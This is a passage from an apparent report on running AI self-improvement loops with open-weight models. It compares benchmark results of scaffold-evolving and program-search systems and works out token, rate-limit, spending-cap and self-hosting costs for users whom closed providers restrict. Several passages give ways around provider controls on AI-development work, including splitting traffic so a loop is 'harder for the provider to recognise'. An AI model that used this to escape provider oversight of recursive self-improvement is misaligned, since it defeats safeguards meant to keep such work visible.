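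*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* reports a similar rise, from 17% to 53% on a random subset of SWE-bench Verified. The paper's loop promotes the best agent so far to the role of editor, according to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026). One sub-agent then studies the archive of results and proposes a change, another writes the code, and a separate step verifies it. Zhang and colleagues imitated this approach in the version of their system that always picks the best agent as parent, which reached 39.7%. The 53% came from different tasks and a different starting agent, so the two scores don't show which system is weaker.

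### Moving a finished scaffold to another model

If a user loses access to the model that wrote a scaffold, the scaffold's usefulness to them depends on how well it works with a replacement model.

Zhang and colleagues took the best agent from each run and replaced its underlying model. On SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 19.0% with the starting scaffold and 59.5% with the evolved one, a bigger gain than Claude 3.5 Sonnet had made during the loop. o3-mini's score rose only from 23.0% to 33.0%. The Polyglot scaffold hardly helped. It raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 32.0% to 33.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 35.6% to 36.8%, about three extra exercises out of 225 in each case.

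Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvements generalise across models. The SWE-bench figures support this, but the Polyglot figures barely do. A scaffold that compensates for one model's weaknesses may be of little help to a model without them. All the replacements were also closed models, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a user switched to an open-weight model.

### Coding loops that ran entirely on open weights

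The Huxley-Gödel Machine, from the Saudi university KAUST, changes how the loop chooses a parent. An agent that solves many tasks may still produce poor offspring, so the system evaluates each agent by its *clade*, meaning the agent and all its descendants. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* calls this measure clade-level metaproductivity.

For each agent, the program adds up the clade's successes, S, and failures, F. It then draws a random number from a bell-like distribution centred near (1 + S) / (2 + S + F) and picks the agent with the highest draw. Suppose agent A solved 6 of its 10 tasks and its descendants solved 20 of 50, while agent B solved 5 of 10 and its descendants solved 35 of 50. The centre is about 0.44 for A and 0.66 for B, so B is more likely to become the next parent despite its own lower score.

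In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran this system and their own extension of it on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The editing agent in the original system sees the record of one failure, and the extension also lets it compare one agent's records on two tasks, or two agents' records on the same task. Both systems started from the same agent and had the same budget of 200 task evaluations and 24 edits. The runs took 40 to 96 hours on eight H100 processors, which is far more than most hobbyists can afford but within a university's means.

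| Test | Start | Huxley-Gödel | Mendel Gödel |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| Polyglot subset | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro, using the Polyglot scaffold | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, using the Polyglot scaffold | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, using Qwen's scaffold | 50.0% | 60.0% | 66.7% |
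| SWE-bench Verified on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, using Qwen's scaffold | 45.0% | 70.0% | 75.0% |

A scaffold loop can therefore run and improve without any closed model, and the improved scaffold can help other open-weight models. The Polyglot gains are large, but the SWE-bench Verified gains are less certain. The entire Huxley-Gödel improvement is three extra solved tasks, and at a score of around 70%, a sample of 60 tasks has a standard error of about 6 percentage points.

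The budget may also have been unfair to the older system. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) puts the original method's budget at 8,000 evaluations for one task, 40 times what Liu and colleagues allowed. They tested the Huxley-Gödel Machine with an open-weight model on a small budget, so their figures don't show the best it can do.

Neither system has shown that a loop on an open-weight model can match one on a closed model. Liu and colleagues point out that their evolved Qwen agent scored 93.3% on the full Polyglot benchmark, above GPT-5, but the GPT-5 score comes from a public leaderboard and was achieved without the loop. The comparison shows that an open-weight model with a good scaffold can outperform a closed model with an ordinary scaffold. Running the loop on GPT-5 might well have produced an even higher score.

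A hobbyist in 2026 can probably start with a better open-weight agent than the leading academic loop of 2025 produced on rented models. The Qwen agent solved 68.3% of its tasks before any self-improvement, while the Darwin Gödel Machine finished at 50.0% with a closed model from 2024. The comparison is inexact because the starting agents and scored tasks differed, and newer models may have seen more of this public benchmark during training.

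A user can also mix the two kinds of model. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra for its main runs but Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3 models for several supporting experiments. In one, only the agents that attempted tasks during the search for a better paper-writing system ran on Nemotron. In another, on mathematical proofs, Nemotron 3 Ultra powered the task agents, the agents that edited them and the graders. A loop arranged like the paper-writing one would send a closed provider only part of its traffic, which would make the loop harder for the provider to recognise.

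### Loops that search for one excellent answer

Some loops improve a program that solves a particular problem rather than an agent that solves many. These loops follow the design of AlphaEvolve, a closed system from Google DeepMind. It keeps a database of programs, shows a language model some of the better ones, asks for an improvement, scores the result and adds it to the database. OpenEvolve is an open-source implementation of the same process. Its users choose the language model, so if a provider blocks one model, the rest of the system is unaffected.

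In *ThetaEvolve*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2025) built on OpenEvolve to test whether such a system needs a large closed model. They simplified OpenEvolve, enlarged its database from 70 programs to 10,000 and ran it on DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with only 8 billion parameters. In some runs they also trained the model on its own attempts. Each round produced 512 programs, and they ran each main experiment three times with different random seeds.

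One of the problems was to pack 26 circles into a square so that their radii add up to as much as possible:

| System | Models | Sum of the radii |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Pro | 2.63586276 |
| ShinkaEvolve | Six closed models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini | 2.63598283 |
| ThetaEvolve | One open-weight 8B model | 2.63598308 |

The small model beat AlphaEvolve with and without extra training. Its lead over ShinkaEvolve is too small to mean much, because ThetaEvolve's scoring program let circles overlap by up to one millionth. Correcting the 26 radii for this lowers their sum by up to 0.000026, about a hundred times the lead. The corrected result still beats AlphaEvolve's. The 8B model also set a new record on the first autocorrelation inequality, another problem from the AlphaEvolve papers, and came close to AlphaEvolve on several others.

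This is closer to a match than anything the coding loops achieved, because the open-weight system worked on the same problems as the closed ones and reached the same results. However, its design and budget were different. Wang and colleagues showed that these records do not require a closed model, but they did not show that their 8B model is as good at the work as Gemini. With the same database and 512 attempts per round, Gemini might have reached those results much sooner.

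*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) went further with a self-training loop called TTT-Discover. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b makes 512 attempts at a problem, training adjusts its weights in favour of the best attempts, and the adjusted model makes the next 512. After 50 rounds, the user keeps the best of the 25,600 solutions.

Ordinary training maximizes the average reward, which is the wrong goal when only the best attempt matters. TTT-Discover therefore gives an attempt with reward R a weight of e^(βR), divided by the average of e^(βR) over the group. Suppose nine attempts earn a reward of 1 and the tenth earns 1.5. If β is 2, the tenth attempt gets 2.3 times the average weight. If β is 10, it gets 9.4 times the average weight, and the other nine have little influence.

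| Problem | Best human | Best earlier AI | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős' minimum overlap problem (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380876 |
| Calculation on an A100 processor, in microseconds | 4,531 | None | 2,198 |
| The same calculation on an H100 processor | 1,371 | None | 1,161 |
| AtCoder programming contest (higher is better) | 566,997 | 558,026 | 567,062 |
| Removing noise from single-cell data (higher is better) | 0.64 | None | 0.71 |

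The gains vary greatly. The new program for the A100 takes less than half as long as the best human one, while the contest entry won by about a hundredth of one percent. As controls, Yuksekgonul and colleagues gave the untrained model 25,600 independent attempts and ran OpenEvolve with the same model and number of attempts. They acknowledge that the OpenEvolve control was weak, because its long prompts often left the model too little room to finish an answer.

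TTT-Discover used an open-weight model and a different method to beat earlier AI records, which had relied on closed models. Closed models are generally more capable, but in this case users have more freedom to modify the open-weight model.

The runs did use a company's service, Tinker from Thinking Machines, which trains open-weight models for customers. Thinking Machines could in principle refuse a customer, but the model is also available elsewhere. *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) describes runs of the same search on gpt-oss-120b and the much smaller Qwen3-8B using vLLM, which anyone can use to run a model on their own machines. Those runs kept the weights fixed, so they are a substitute for TTT-Discover's search but not for its training.

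#### A direct comparison of training data

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) provides one of the few controlled comparisons between an open-weight model's work and a closed model's. In its method, SEAL, the open-weight Qwen2.5-7B reads a passage, writes out facts that follow from it, and trains on what it wrote. The model then answers questions without seeing the passage, and the loop reinforces the kind of writing that led to better answers.

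Before reinforcement, training on Qwen's own writing gave 39.7% correct answers, compared with 46.3% for training on text written by GPT-4.1. After reinforcement, Qwen's writing gave 47.0%, having surpassed GPT-4.1's text after only two rounds of 50 passages each.

The closed model was better at first, but the loop removed its advantage. However, the comparison was between a small model trained on this exact task and a large one that was not. The result is encouraging for someone who loses access to a closed model as a source of training data for a narrow purpose. It provides little evidence about broad skills such as designing experiments, where there may be no quick test of whether the training data helped.

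### Karpathy's loop without a closed model

Most later versions of *autoresearch* are still designed for a closed model. *Workflow Closure Is Not Scientific Closure in Auto-Research Systems* (2026) lists versions for Claude Code, Gemini and Codex, and others that apply the same procedure outside machine learning. They all use the same short cycle, so replacing the model takes little work.

The same paper also covers agents that run on self-hosted open-weight models. When the task is to choose good values for a fixed list of settings, such as the learning rate, classical search methods consistently beat language-model agents. These methods, which include CMA-ES and TPE, use past scores to decide which values to try next. When the agent is allowed to rewrite the training code freely, the gap narrows substantially, even with an open-weight model.

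The classical methods are perhaps the more important part of this finding for provider restrictions. A hobbyist who only wants better settings can use a free algorithm that involves no language model, so providers have no request to filter. A language model is most useful when the search includes new code, and an open-weight model can evidently contribute there.

*Diversity over Scale* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) gives much fuller results for a similar loop. Nananukul and Kejriwal ran the loop on 22 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best machine-learning program for a task. In each round, a model received the best program so far, a short note on strategy and a list of recent crashes, then wrote a new program and revised the note. Each run lasted 200 rounds on a laptop without a graphics processor, while the models ran on hosted services.

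The experiments covered five small open-weight models separately, the same five as a team, and two larger open-weight models. In the team version, each of the five models wrote a program in every round, and the best program won. Every run in a competition started from the same program.

| Model | Programs that ran | Error removed on practice data | Error removed on test data | Medals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
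| Ministral 8B | 8% | 13.9% | 7.8% | 3 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 27% | 28.5% | 27.6% | 3 |
| Five small models together | 38% | 41.7% | 38.1% | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66% | 14.6% | 12.4% | 2 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 82% | 41.9% | 41.4% | 6 |

These loops all ran, but only 117 of 170 runs ended with a better program than they started with. Single models tended to get stuck, spending at least 80% of their rounds in stretches of 20 or more without progress. Larger models did not always do better. The 70-billion-parameter Llama performed about as well as the 8-billion-parameter version and far worse than the team of small models.

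The experiment did not include a closed model. Nananukul and Kejriwal note that the best agents built on frontier models win medals in up to 80% of these competitions, against 27% for their best open-weight run. They warn against a direct comparison, because those agents ran for 12 to 24 hours per competition. The gap reflects differences in model, scaffold, hardware and running time, so it can't all be attributed to open weights.

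A second task was to speed up a program on a simulated chip, using a recruitment exercise that Anthropic had published. None of the five small models made meaningful progress alone. Together they removed 11.1% of the running time when the feedback said only that a program was wrong, and 8.3% when it also named the failed check. Qwen 3.5 122B removed 30.5% with the simpler feedback and nothing with the fuller feedback, an odd result that suggests luck played a large part.

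### Overfitting and selective reporting

A loop keeps whatever scores well, so it also keeps changes that were just lucky. Suppose a loop tests 20 equally good versions, and chance shifts each score by about 3 points. The highest scorer will look, on average, 5.6 points better than it is. A user who reports that score will be claiming an improvement that didn't happen.

In a Kaggle competition to identify plants from their leaves, Ministral's loop selected a program that did better than the starting program on the practice data but had 80% higher error on the test data. Nananukul and Kejriwal could detect this because the loop had no access to the test data.

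The coding loops differed in whether they kept the benchmark's hidden tests out of the improvement process. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the model that diagnosed failures on SWE-bench also received the hidden tests for the failed task. It was instructed to propose improvements that were not specific to any one problem, but it could still have learned what this benchmark tends to reward. Liu and colleagues withheld the tests and their results from the agents.

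Tests on other benchmarks help show whether a gain is real. The scaffold that the Darwin Gödel Machine evolved on SWE-bench raised the Polyglot score from 14.2% to 28.9%, almost as much as a loop run on Polyglot itself. The scaffold evolved on Polyglot raised the SWE-bench score only from 20.0% to 24.5%. The Huxley-Gödel scaffold that Liu and colleagues evolved on Polyglot did slightly worse than the starting scaffold on SWE-bench Pro. So some loops produce generally useful tools while others mostly overfit to their own benchmark, and the score during the run isn't enough to distinguish them.

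*EvoAgentBench* (2026) is better designed for this purpose. It lets methods learn only from training tasks, ends the learning before the test begins, and runs each method three times to report the uncertainty. It also uses only open-weight models, which makes the experiments easier to repeat after a company withdraws a model from its API.

Selective reporting is harder to detect than overfitting. A researcher whose loop fails on an open-weight model may switch to a stronger model or abandon the project, and either way the failure goes unpublished. Published successes so far show that open-weight loops can work, but not how often they work when a student tries one. Yuksekgonul and colleagues reduce the problem by reporting every task they attempted. Wang and colleagues report averages as well as the best of three runs, though the records they emphasise come from the best runs.

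Nananukul and Kejriwal's headline figure is that five small models together had 25.4% less error than the average small model alone. The group's advantage over its strongest member, Qwen 3.5 9B, was 5.8% and not statistically significant. The paper reports both figures, but a reader who saw only the first might think that a hobbyist needs all five models.

Differences in starting scores can mislead in the same way. The results table in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* includes methods that started at 9.4% on SWE-bench Verified and others that started above 70%. A weak starting agent leaves many easy problems to fix, so a 30-point gain on an old closed model is not evidence that the model is better for self-improvement than a newer open-weight model that gained 10 points.

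### How large the remaining gap is

None of these experiments runs a complete loop on both a leading closed model and a leading open-weight model with everything else equal. The best evidence on current models comes from long tasks that are not loops. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026) gave the open-weight DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and OpenAI's closed GPT-6.1 Sol the same task of writing mathematical claims and proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

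On one of the two units of work, the DeepSeek model took 49 minutes and GPT-6.1 Sol took 39. Over both units, the DeepSeek model produced substantial proofs at about a sixth of GPT-6.1 Sol's estimated cost, but left one claim unproved. GPT-6.1 Sol proved a precise version of that claim after someone clarified what it should say, so the two models may not have had equal help. The paper concludes that open-weight models could take over part of the work. That is nearly enough for a loop that can easily discard failures, but a single missing proof can spoil a project that needs all of them.

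People often summarise the gap between closed and open-weight models in months, or in points on an index that averages many tests. Such an average can understate the gap in long agentic work because errors accumulate. Suppose one model gets 99% of steps right, another gets 98%, and a task fails if any of its 100 steps goes wrong. The first model completes 37% of tasks and the second 13%, although they would score almost the same on a test of single steps.

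The same average may overstate the gap in a self-improvement loop. The loop scores every proposal and discards the bad ones, so a weaker model can compensate by making more proposals. In the Kaggle experiment, about 4.5 of every 100 programs by Qwen 3.5 122B set a new best score, compared with 1.4 of every 100 by the small models. At those rates, 20 proposals from the larger model or 65 from the smaller ones give a 60% chance of at least one improvement. Making more proposals helps only if testing each one takes few resources and the weaker model has some chance of success. On the chip exercise, 200 attempts by each small model working alone achieved almost nothing.

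Scaffolds complicate the measurement further. With the starting scaffold, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 45.0% of the SWE-bench tasks that Liu and colleagues used, well below the much smaller Qwen model. With a scaffold that Qwen had evolved, it solved 75.0%. Part of an apparent difference between models may therefore come from a poor fit between model and scaffold, which a scaffold loop can fix.

The gap between the closed and open-weight models available to a blocked user also depends on what the provider still offers. If requests about AI development fall back to an older Claude model, the relevant comparison is between the open-weight model and that older one. If a provider trains its newest model to be worse at AI research, as Anthropic reportedly did with Fable 5.2, the gap narrows in the skill these users want.

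## What a loop costs under rate limits and on self-hosted models

Users who lose access to a closed model have to consider price as well as capability when choosing a replacement. For those who keep access, a self-improvement loop may still run slowly or stop halfway because providers limit each customer's usage.

### How API limits work

Providers cap each customer's requests and tokens per minute. A program that sends many tiny requests can hit the request limit while staying far below the token limit. Anthropic's *Rate limits* explains that a customer's allowance refills continuously up to a maximum rather than resetting at fixed intervals. A limit of 60 requests per minute might be enforced as one request per second.

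A request that exceeds the limit returns an error, usually with the number of seconds to wait. The providers' standard software waits and tries again, so an overnight loop slows down but keeps running unattended. A monthly spending cap is more disruptive. When an Anthropic customer reaches it, every request fails until the start of the next month, unless the customer obtains a higher cap.

The limits depend on the customer's usage tier. The table gives the figures that Anthropic and OpenAI's *Rate limits* listed in late November 2026 and that Google listed in July. OpenAI's token figures apply to its Astra, Sol and Terra models.

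| Tier | How a customer qualifies | Spending cap | Tokens per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Build | $5 in credit purchases | $500 a month | 1 million |
| OpenAI Launch | $100 in credit purchases | $5,000 a month | 4 million |
| OpenAI Grow | $500 in credit purchases | $200,000 a month | 40 million |
| Anthropic Start | Usage history and account standing | $500 a month | Fable: 500,000 in, 100,000 out; Opus 5.5: 2 million in, 400,000 out |
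| Anthropic Build | As above | $1,000 a month | Fable: 1.5 million in, 300,000 out; Opus 5.5: 5 million in, 1 million out |
| Anthropic Scale | As above | $200,000 a month | Fable: 4 million in, 800,000 out; Opus 5.5: 10 million in, 2 million out |
| Google Tier 1 | A linked billing account | $250 | Shown only in the customer's account |
| Google Tier 2 | $100 paid, and 3 days since the first payment | $2,000 | Shown only in the customer's account |
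| Google Tier 3 | $1,000 paid, and 30 days since the first payment | $20,000 to over $100,000 | Shown only in the customer's account |

(Anthropic lists its three sets of token limits without labels, so matching them to the tiers in ascending order is an inference.)

OpenAI's tiers are the easiest to move up, since anyone who buys $500 of credit reaches the top one automatically. Anthropic has more discretion and may start new customers in an Evaluation tier with lower limits, to prevent fraud, it says. It raises those limits as customers build up a history. Google also limits spending in any ten-minute period, to $10 in Tier 1 and $200 in higher tiers.

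Anthropic's token limits are more generous than they look because they don't count text the model has already read and cached. An agent rereads the same code and instructions at every step, so this exemption can cover most of its input. OpenAI counts cached tokens toward its rate limits, according to *OpenAI API Rate Limits* (Cable, 2026).

OpenAI says it limits usage to prevent abuse, share access fairly and manage the load on its servers. Anthropic gives similar reasons, and neither company mentions slowing down AI research. If they wanted to obstruct self-improvement loops, they probably wouldn't have raised their limits so much while the models were getting better at AI research. In September 2025, OpenAI raised the entry limit for GPT-5 from 30,000 to 500,000 tokens a minute, according to Willison (2025), *gpt-5 and gpt-5-mini rate limit updates*. Anthropic made the same increase for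 input tokens in May 2026, after a deal involving the Colossus 1 data centre, according to MindStudio's *Claude Code Rate Limits Just Doubled*.

Buying access through a cloud company changes the rate limits only in some cases. AWS's *Rate limits and quotas* states that Anthropic manages the limits for its Claude platform on AWS, using the same tiers as for direct customers. Microsoft's Azure has its own quota for OpenAI's models, so a customer of both Microsoft and OpenAI can use two allowances.

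### How subscription limits differ

A subscriber pays a flat monthly fee, and the provider limits use over hours and weeks. On August 28, 2025, Anthropic added weekly limits to its existing limit, which reset every five hours. It told subscribers by email that the reasons were account sharing, resale and people who ran Claude around the clock. *Claude Code weekly rate limits* (thebestmoshe, 2025), a discussion forum post, reproduces the email. Anthropic estimated that the change would affect less than 5% of subscribers.

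Willison (2025) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic called some of the round-the-clock uses "remarkable" and said it wanted to enable them. But a few were very expensive to support, and one customer on a $200 plan had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of the model. VentureBeat reported that many developers thought the limits punished a large group for the actions of a few.

Anthropic complained about how much people used Claude and who was paying. That complaint would cover a self-improvement loop that runs every night, but also an agent that runs just as often to convert an old accounting system to a new programming language.

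Anthropic's weekly limits were still in force in July 2026. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported that subscribers could use up to half their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until July 7, after which they would need usage credits. Anthropic had doubled the five-hour limit for Claude Code in May. OpenAI also applies five-hour and weekly limits to subscribers who use its coding agent, Codex.

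The weekly limits reduce the savings from running a loop on a subscription, and Anthropic has also blocked some third-party tools from using subscriptions. If a loop exceeds the weekly allowance, its owner has to pay by the token, through credits or an API key.

### How long one loop takes

This estimate uses a scaffold loop about the size of the Darwin Gödel Machine, with 80 generations and 60 test tasks in each. It assumes that each task uses half a million tokens, which is roughly what an agent uses if it takes 20 steps, adds about 2,500 new tokens at each step and rereads everything so far. For simplicity, the estimate leaves out the tokens that the agents use to edit themselves.

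**80 generations × 60 tasks × 500,000 tokens = 2.4 billion tokens**

At 2 million tokens a minute, the loop takes 20 hours. At 50,000 tokens a minute it takes about 33 days, and at the old entry limit of 30,000 it would have taken almost eight weeks. At OpenAI's current entry-tier limit of 1 million, it takes 40 hours.

Applying Anthropic's limits requires a further assumption about the mix of tokens. Suppose each task's half million tokens consist of 440,000 read from the cache, 50,000 of fresh input and 10,000 of output. The whole loop then uses 2,112 million cached tokens, 240 million fresh input tokens and 48 million output tokens. Only the fresh input and output count toward the limits. On Fable in the Start tier, each takes at least eight hours, so the loop could finish overnight. On Opus 5.5, the minimum is two hours.

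In OpenAI's top tier, the token limit alone would allow the loop to finish in one hour, but other delays matter more. OpenAI advises customers above 1 million input tokens a minute to increase their traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. At that pace, a loop that starts at 1 million tokens a minute needs almost three hours. The generations also run in order, so each can start only after the slowest task in the previous one finishes. The Darwin Gödel Machine's run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, so doubling the rate limit would make little difference.

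Users can also reduce the total number of tokens by testing agents in stages, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does. If half the new agents failed a first stage of 10 tasks and went no further, the average would fall from 60 tasks per agent to 35, and the loop would need 1.4 billion tokens.

### What it costs on a closed model

The prices below come from OpenAI's *Flagship models*, Anthropic's *Pricing* and, for Luna, OpenAI. They include the 25% surcharge both companies add for caching new input.

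| Model | Fresh input | Cached input | Output | Whole loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $2,400 | $845 | $1,920 | $5,165 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $2,400 | $422 | $1,920 | $4,742 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $1,200 | $422 | $960 | $2,582 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol or Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $600 | $211 | $480 | $1,291 |
| GPT-6 Luna or Claude Haiku 5.5 | $30 | $21 | $24 | $75 |

The most expensive model costs almost 70 times as much as the cheapest. Few hobbyists would spend $5,000 on one experiment, but a funded research group might, and almost anyone could afford $75. The comparison between companies is approximate because their models divide text into tokens differently. Anthropic says its recent models use about 30% more tokens than its older ones for the same text.

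These totals also depend on caching. Without it, the loop would cost $20,736 on Astra or Fable, about four times as much. Anthropic's cheaper form of caching expires after five minutes, so if an agent waits ten minutes for a test suite, its next step costs the full input price again. Keeping the cache for an hour avoids this, but storing the text then costs twice the ordinary input price instead of 1.25 times.

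Both providers halve the price of batch requests, which they answer when they have spare capacity. This discount suits agents poorly because each of an agent's 20 steps depends on the one before. Each generation also depends on the last, so the example contains 1,600 steps that have to happen in order. OpenAI also offers 30% off requests that it completes within two hours. If every step took the full two hours, the loop would take more than four months.

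Distillation suits batches much better because no question depends on the answer to another. Collecting 50,000 answers of 2,000 tokens each to 200-token questions would cost $4,080 on GPT-6.2 Astra, or $2,040 in batches. OpenAI also limits how many tokens can wait in the batch queue. For the earlier GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a limit of 3 million tokens in the Build tier and 15 billion in the Grow tier. The questions contain 10 million tokens, so at the lower limit the user would have to submit them in at least four instalments.

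#### Spending caps

A spending cap can delay a loop much longer than a limit on tokens per minute. On Fable 5.2, the example loop could finish overnight under the Start tier's token limits (if the limit for "Fable 5.x" includes that model), but it would cost more than nine times the tier's monthly cap of $500. A customer would have to spread it over ten calendar months in the Start tier or five in the Build tier. It could run without a break only in the Scale tier.

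At OpenAI, someone who buys enough credit to run the loop on Astra passes the $500 threshold and gets a monthly limit of $200,000, so the spending limit doesn't block the loop. Anthropic's customers can request a higher tier, but Anthropic decides whether to grant it, so it can use the spending cap to hold back a user without accusing anyone of breaking the rules. At Google, a loop that cost $1,291 would exceed Tier 1's cap five times over but fit within Tier 2's.

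Spending caps that users set themselves are less reliable overnight. Google's optional project cap takes effect about ten minutes late, according to Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*, and the user pays for whatever the program spends in the meantime.

#### Karpathy's loop

Karpathy's *autoresearch* is too small for either kind of limit to matter. If each of its 100 nightly experiments uses 150,000 tokens, in the same mix as before, a night uses 15 million tokens and costs about $32 on Astra, $8 on Sol or 47 cents on Luna. At 12 experiments an hour, the agent uses 30,000 tokens a minute, which would have only just fit within the entry limits of early 2025. Renting the graphics processor that trains the small model, at an assumed $3 an hour, adds about $25 a night, which is more than the language model costs on Sol or Luna.

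#### Prices are falling

Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6.2 Astra und Sol* reports that OpenAI charges 20% less for ordinary input and output on GPT-6.2 Astra than on GPT-6 Astra, and 60% less for cached input. This reduces the cost of the loop in the example by almost a third, from $7,512 to $5,165. OpenAI also says that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model it has released externally to reach the level "High" for AI self-improvement in its own assessment. Lowering prices on the model it considers most capable of advancing AI research is hard to reconcile with any plan to use price as a restriction.

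### What a hosted open-weight service costs

A user who leaves a closed API doesn't need to buy hardware. Hosted open-weight services also charge by the token, and the user's program may need only a new address, key and model name. Cable shows how little work this can take, with a few lines of code that redirect requests from OpenAI to another service. (The article appears on the website of Respan, which sells such a service.)

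Prices vary by model and host. In the comparison of mathematical proofs described earlier, the open-weight DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cost about a sixth as much as GPT-6.1 Sol, which has the same token prices as GPT-6.2 Sol. If that ratio also holds for coding, the example would cost about $215 with DeepSeek on a hosted service.

The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of three, partly because some hosts may not discount cached input. If all input cost $0.30 per million tokens and output cost $1.20, the loop would cost $763, still well below its cost on Sol or Sonnet. Luna and Haiku, however, may be cheaper than many open-weight models, so not every user will leave closed providers to save money.

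Hosted services have limits too. GMI Cloud caps tokens per minute for each organisation and places new customers in its lowest tier. A customer who buys $50 of credit moves up within 24 hours.

### Which models run at home

A computer has to hold a model's weights in fast memory, preferably on its graphics card. The amount of memory depends on the number of parameters and on how precisely the computer stores each one:

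**memory in gigabytes = billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8**

Developers usually train models with 16 bits per parameter. Hobbyists often compress them to 4 bits (quantisation), which cuts the memory needed for the parameters to a quarter and usually makes the model slightly worse. The model also needs memory for the text it is processing, and the amount grows with the text's length and the number of tasks running at once. The table allows at least a fifth extra for this, which is enough to run a few tasks at once but not 60.

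| Model | Weights at 4 bits | What can run it |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B, Qwen 3.5 9B | 4 to 5 GB | An ordinary laptop or an 8 GB graphics card |
| gpt-oss-20b | 10 GB | A 16 GB graphics card |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14 GB | A 24 GB graphics card or a laptop with 32 GB of shared memory |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 18 GB | A 24 GB graphics card |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35 GB | Two 24 GB graphics cards or a computer with 64 GB of shared memory |
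| gpt-oss-120b, Qwen 3.5 122B | 60 to 61 GB | One 80 GB server processor or a desktop with 96 GB or more of shared memory |
| Qwen3.8 2.4T | 1,200 GB | At least 18 server processors with 80 GB each |

A hobbyist can run several models at home that have already powered successful loops. Wang and colleagues set their records with an 8-billion-parameter model, and Liu and colleagues improved coding agents with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Willison, who runs models on his own computer as a hobby, wrote in November 2026 about using Qwen 3.8 27B on a laptop. The largest models are too large to run at home, so a user who wants one has to rent hardware or pay a host.

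### How long the loop takes at home

Having enough memory lets a model run but doesn't determine its speed. Suppose a home computer with a 24 GB card runs Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, reading 3,000 tokens a second and writing 100. "A3B" means the model uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, which makes it unusually fast for its size. If the computer caches earlier text, the example takes 22 hours of reading and 133 hours of writing, or about six and a half days.

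Assuming a 500-watt power draw and a price of $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs about $16. Qwen3.8-27B has fewer parameters but uses all of them for every token. Reading half as fast and writing 35 tokens a second, it would need almost 18 days and $43 of electricity.

Someone who already owns a suitable gaming computer therefore pays very little for the loop. Buying one is harder to justify. A $3,000 computer saves about $200 per loop compared with the hosted service, so recovering the price takes 15 loops, or more than three months of continuous use. Compared with Luna or Haiku, it saves only about $60 per loop, and recovering the price takes 51 loops, or 11 months.

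### When rented processors are cheaper

A rented server GPU is much faster because it can work on many tasks at once. Suppose an H100, a common server GPU with 80 GB of memory, rents for $3 an hour and runs the same Qwen model. If it reads 20,000 tokens and writes 2,000 tokens per second across all tasks, it can complete the loop in 10 hours for $30.

The user pays for every hour, though, including the hours when the processor is idle. The share of its capacity that it actually uses is called utilisation. If P is the hourly rent, T is the number of hours at full speed and C is the price of the alternative, renting breaks even at this utilisation:

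**u = P × T / C**

| Alternative to renting | Price of the loop | Break-even utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $5,165 | 0.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol or Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $1,291 | 2.3% |
| Hosted open-weight service (estimate) | $215 | 14% |
| GPT-6 Luna or Claude Haiku 5.5 | $75 | 40% |

The first two rows compare a small open-weight model with much more capable closed ones, which makes the small model look like a better deal than it is. The last two rows show more realistic alternatives for someone content with a small model, but these require the user to keep the processor fairly busy.

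Keeping the processor busy is difficult in a self-improvement loop. Only 60 tasks can run at once, and near the end of each generation the processor may be serving just two or three of them. It also sits idle while the agents wait for test results, or when the loop crashes while its owner is asleep.

Published runs suggest that the real cost can be far higher. Liu and colleagues' runs used 320 to 768 hours of H100 time for only 200 task evaluations and 24 edits, which would cost $960 to $2,304 at $3 an hour. If the cost rose in proportion to the number of evaluations, the example's 4,800 evaluations would cost at least $23,000, several times the price of using Astra. Their tasks may have needed much more than half a million tokens each, or their processors may have been idle most of the time. In either case, $30 is a best-case estimate, and a first attempt is likely to cost more.

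Hosted services can charge less than a user would pay to rent the same processors, and still make a profit, because they combine the traffic of many customers. While one customer's agents are waiting for tests, the host's processors can handle another customer's requests.

#### The cost of labour

Self-hosting also takes time. The user has to install the software, choose a compressed version of the model, find settings that let it fit in memory and check that its tool calls are in the format the scaffold expects. Assuming this takes 15 hours and the user values their time at $40 an hour, the labour costs $600, nearly three times as much as running the loop on the hosted service.

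The labour is mostly a one-time cost. At 30% utilisation, a loop on the rented processor costs $100, which is $115 less than on the hosted service, so the savings cover the labour by the sixth loop. Switching from Luna or Haiku never recovers the labour cost, because a loop on either already costs less than $100. A hobbyist may enjoy the 15 hours of work. At a university with its own cluster, staff may have already done the work, and students often pay nothing for the processors.

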